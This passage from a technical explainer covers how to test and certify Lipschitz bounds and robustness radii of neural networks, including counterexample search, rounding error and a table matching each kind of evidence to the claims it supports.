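The last step is to look for a pair of inputs in the stated region that breaks the bound. The search can start from any input in the region, compute the direction in which the Jacobian stretches most, and move the input to increase that stretch. Power iteration is useful here because it never overestimates a layer's norm. If it finds a vector that a layer stretches by a factor of 1.05, a stated norm of 1 for that layer is wrong. The network's overall bound may still be true, because the product of the layer norms is usually larger than the network's actual Lipschitz constant.

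Rounding error can make a bound look violated when the two inputs being compared are very close together. If rounding changes the outputs by 0.000001, inputs 10^−9 apart can show a slope of 1,000 even where the function is flat. Murray therefore rechecked every counterexample in exact arithmetic. But if a certificate covers the deployed program, a changed label within the certified radius refutes it even if rounding is the only cause.

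A failed search for a counterexample doesn't rule out one among the inputs it didn't try. In the example, an attack that changes the label at a distance of 0.8 refutes the claimed radius of 0.99. If the best attack needs a distance of 1.2, the claim could be true, or the attack could have missed a closer input that changes the label. Tobler and colleagues' attacks on their MNIST network failed on about 97.5% of the test images at radius 0.3, and the certifier proved 95.7% robust. For the roughly 1.8% where the attacks failed but the certifier gave no proof, nobody knows whether a successful attack exists.

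### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A low gradient penalty in training | The average penalty was low at the sampled inputs |
| The steepest slope found in a sample | The Lipschitz constant is at least this large |
| Many fresh random inputs, none steeper than L | Inputs steeper than L are rare under that distribution, at a stated confidence |
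| An attack that fails | That attack didn't succeed on those inputs |
| One pair steeper than the bound, inside the region | The bound is false |
| Power iteration on a layer | The layer's norm is at least this large |
| Upper bounds on every layer, including preprocessing | A global bound, in exact arithmetic |
| A proof over a region | A bound for inputs in that region, in exact arithmetic |
| A valid bound and a large enough margin | No change within the radius alters the label, in exact arithmetic |
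| The same, with proved limits on rounding errors | No change within the radius alters the deployed program's label |
| A formally verified certifier | The certifier's code meets its specification, under the stated assumptions |
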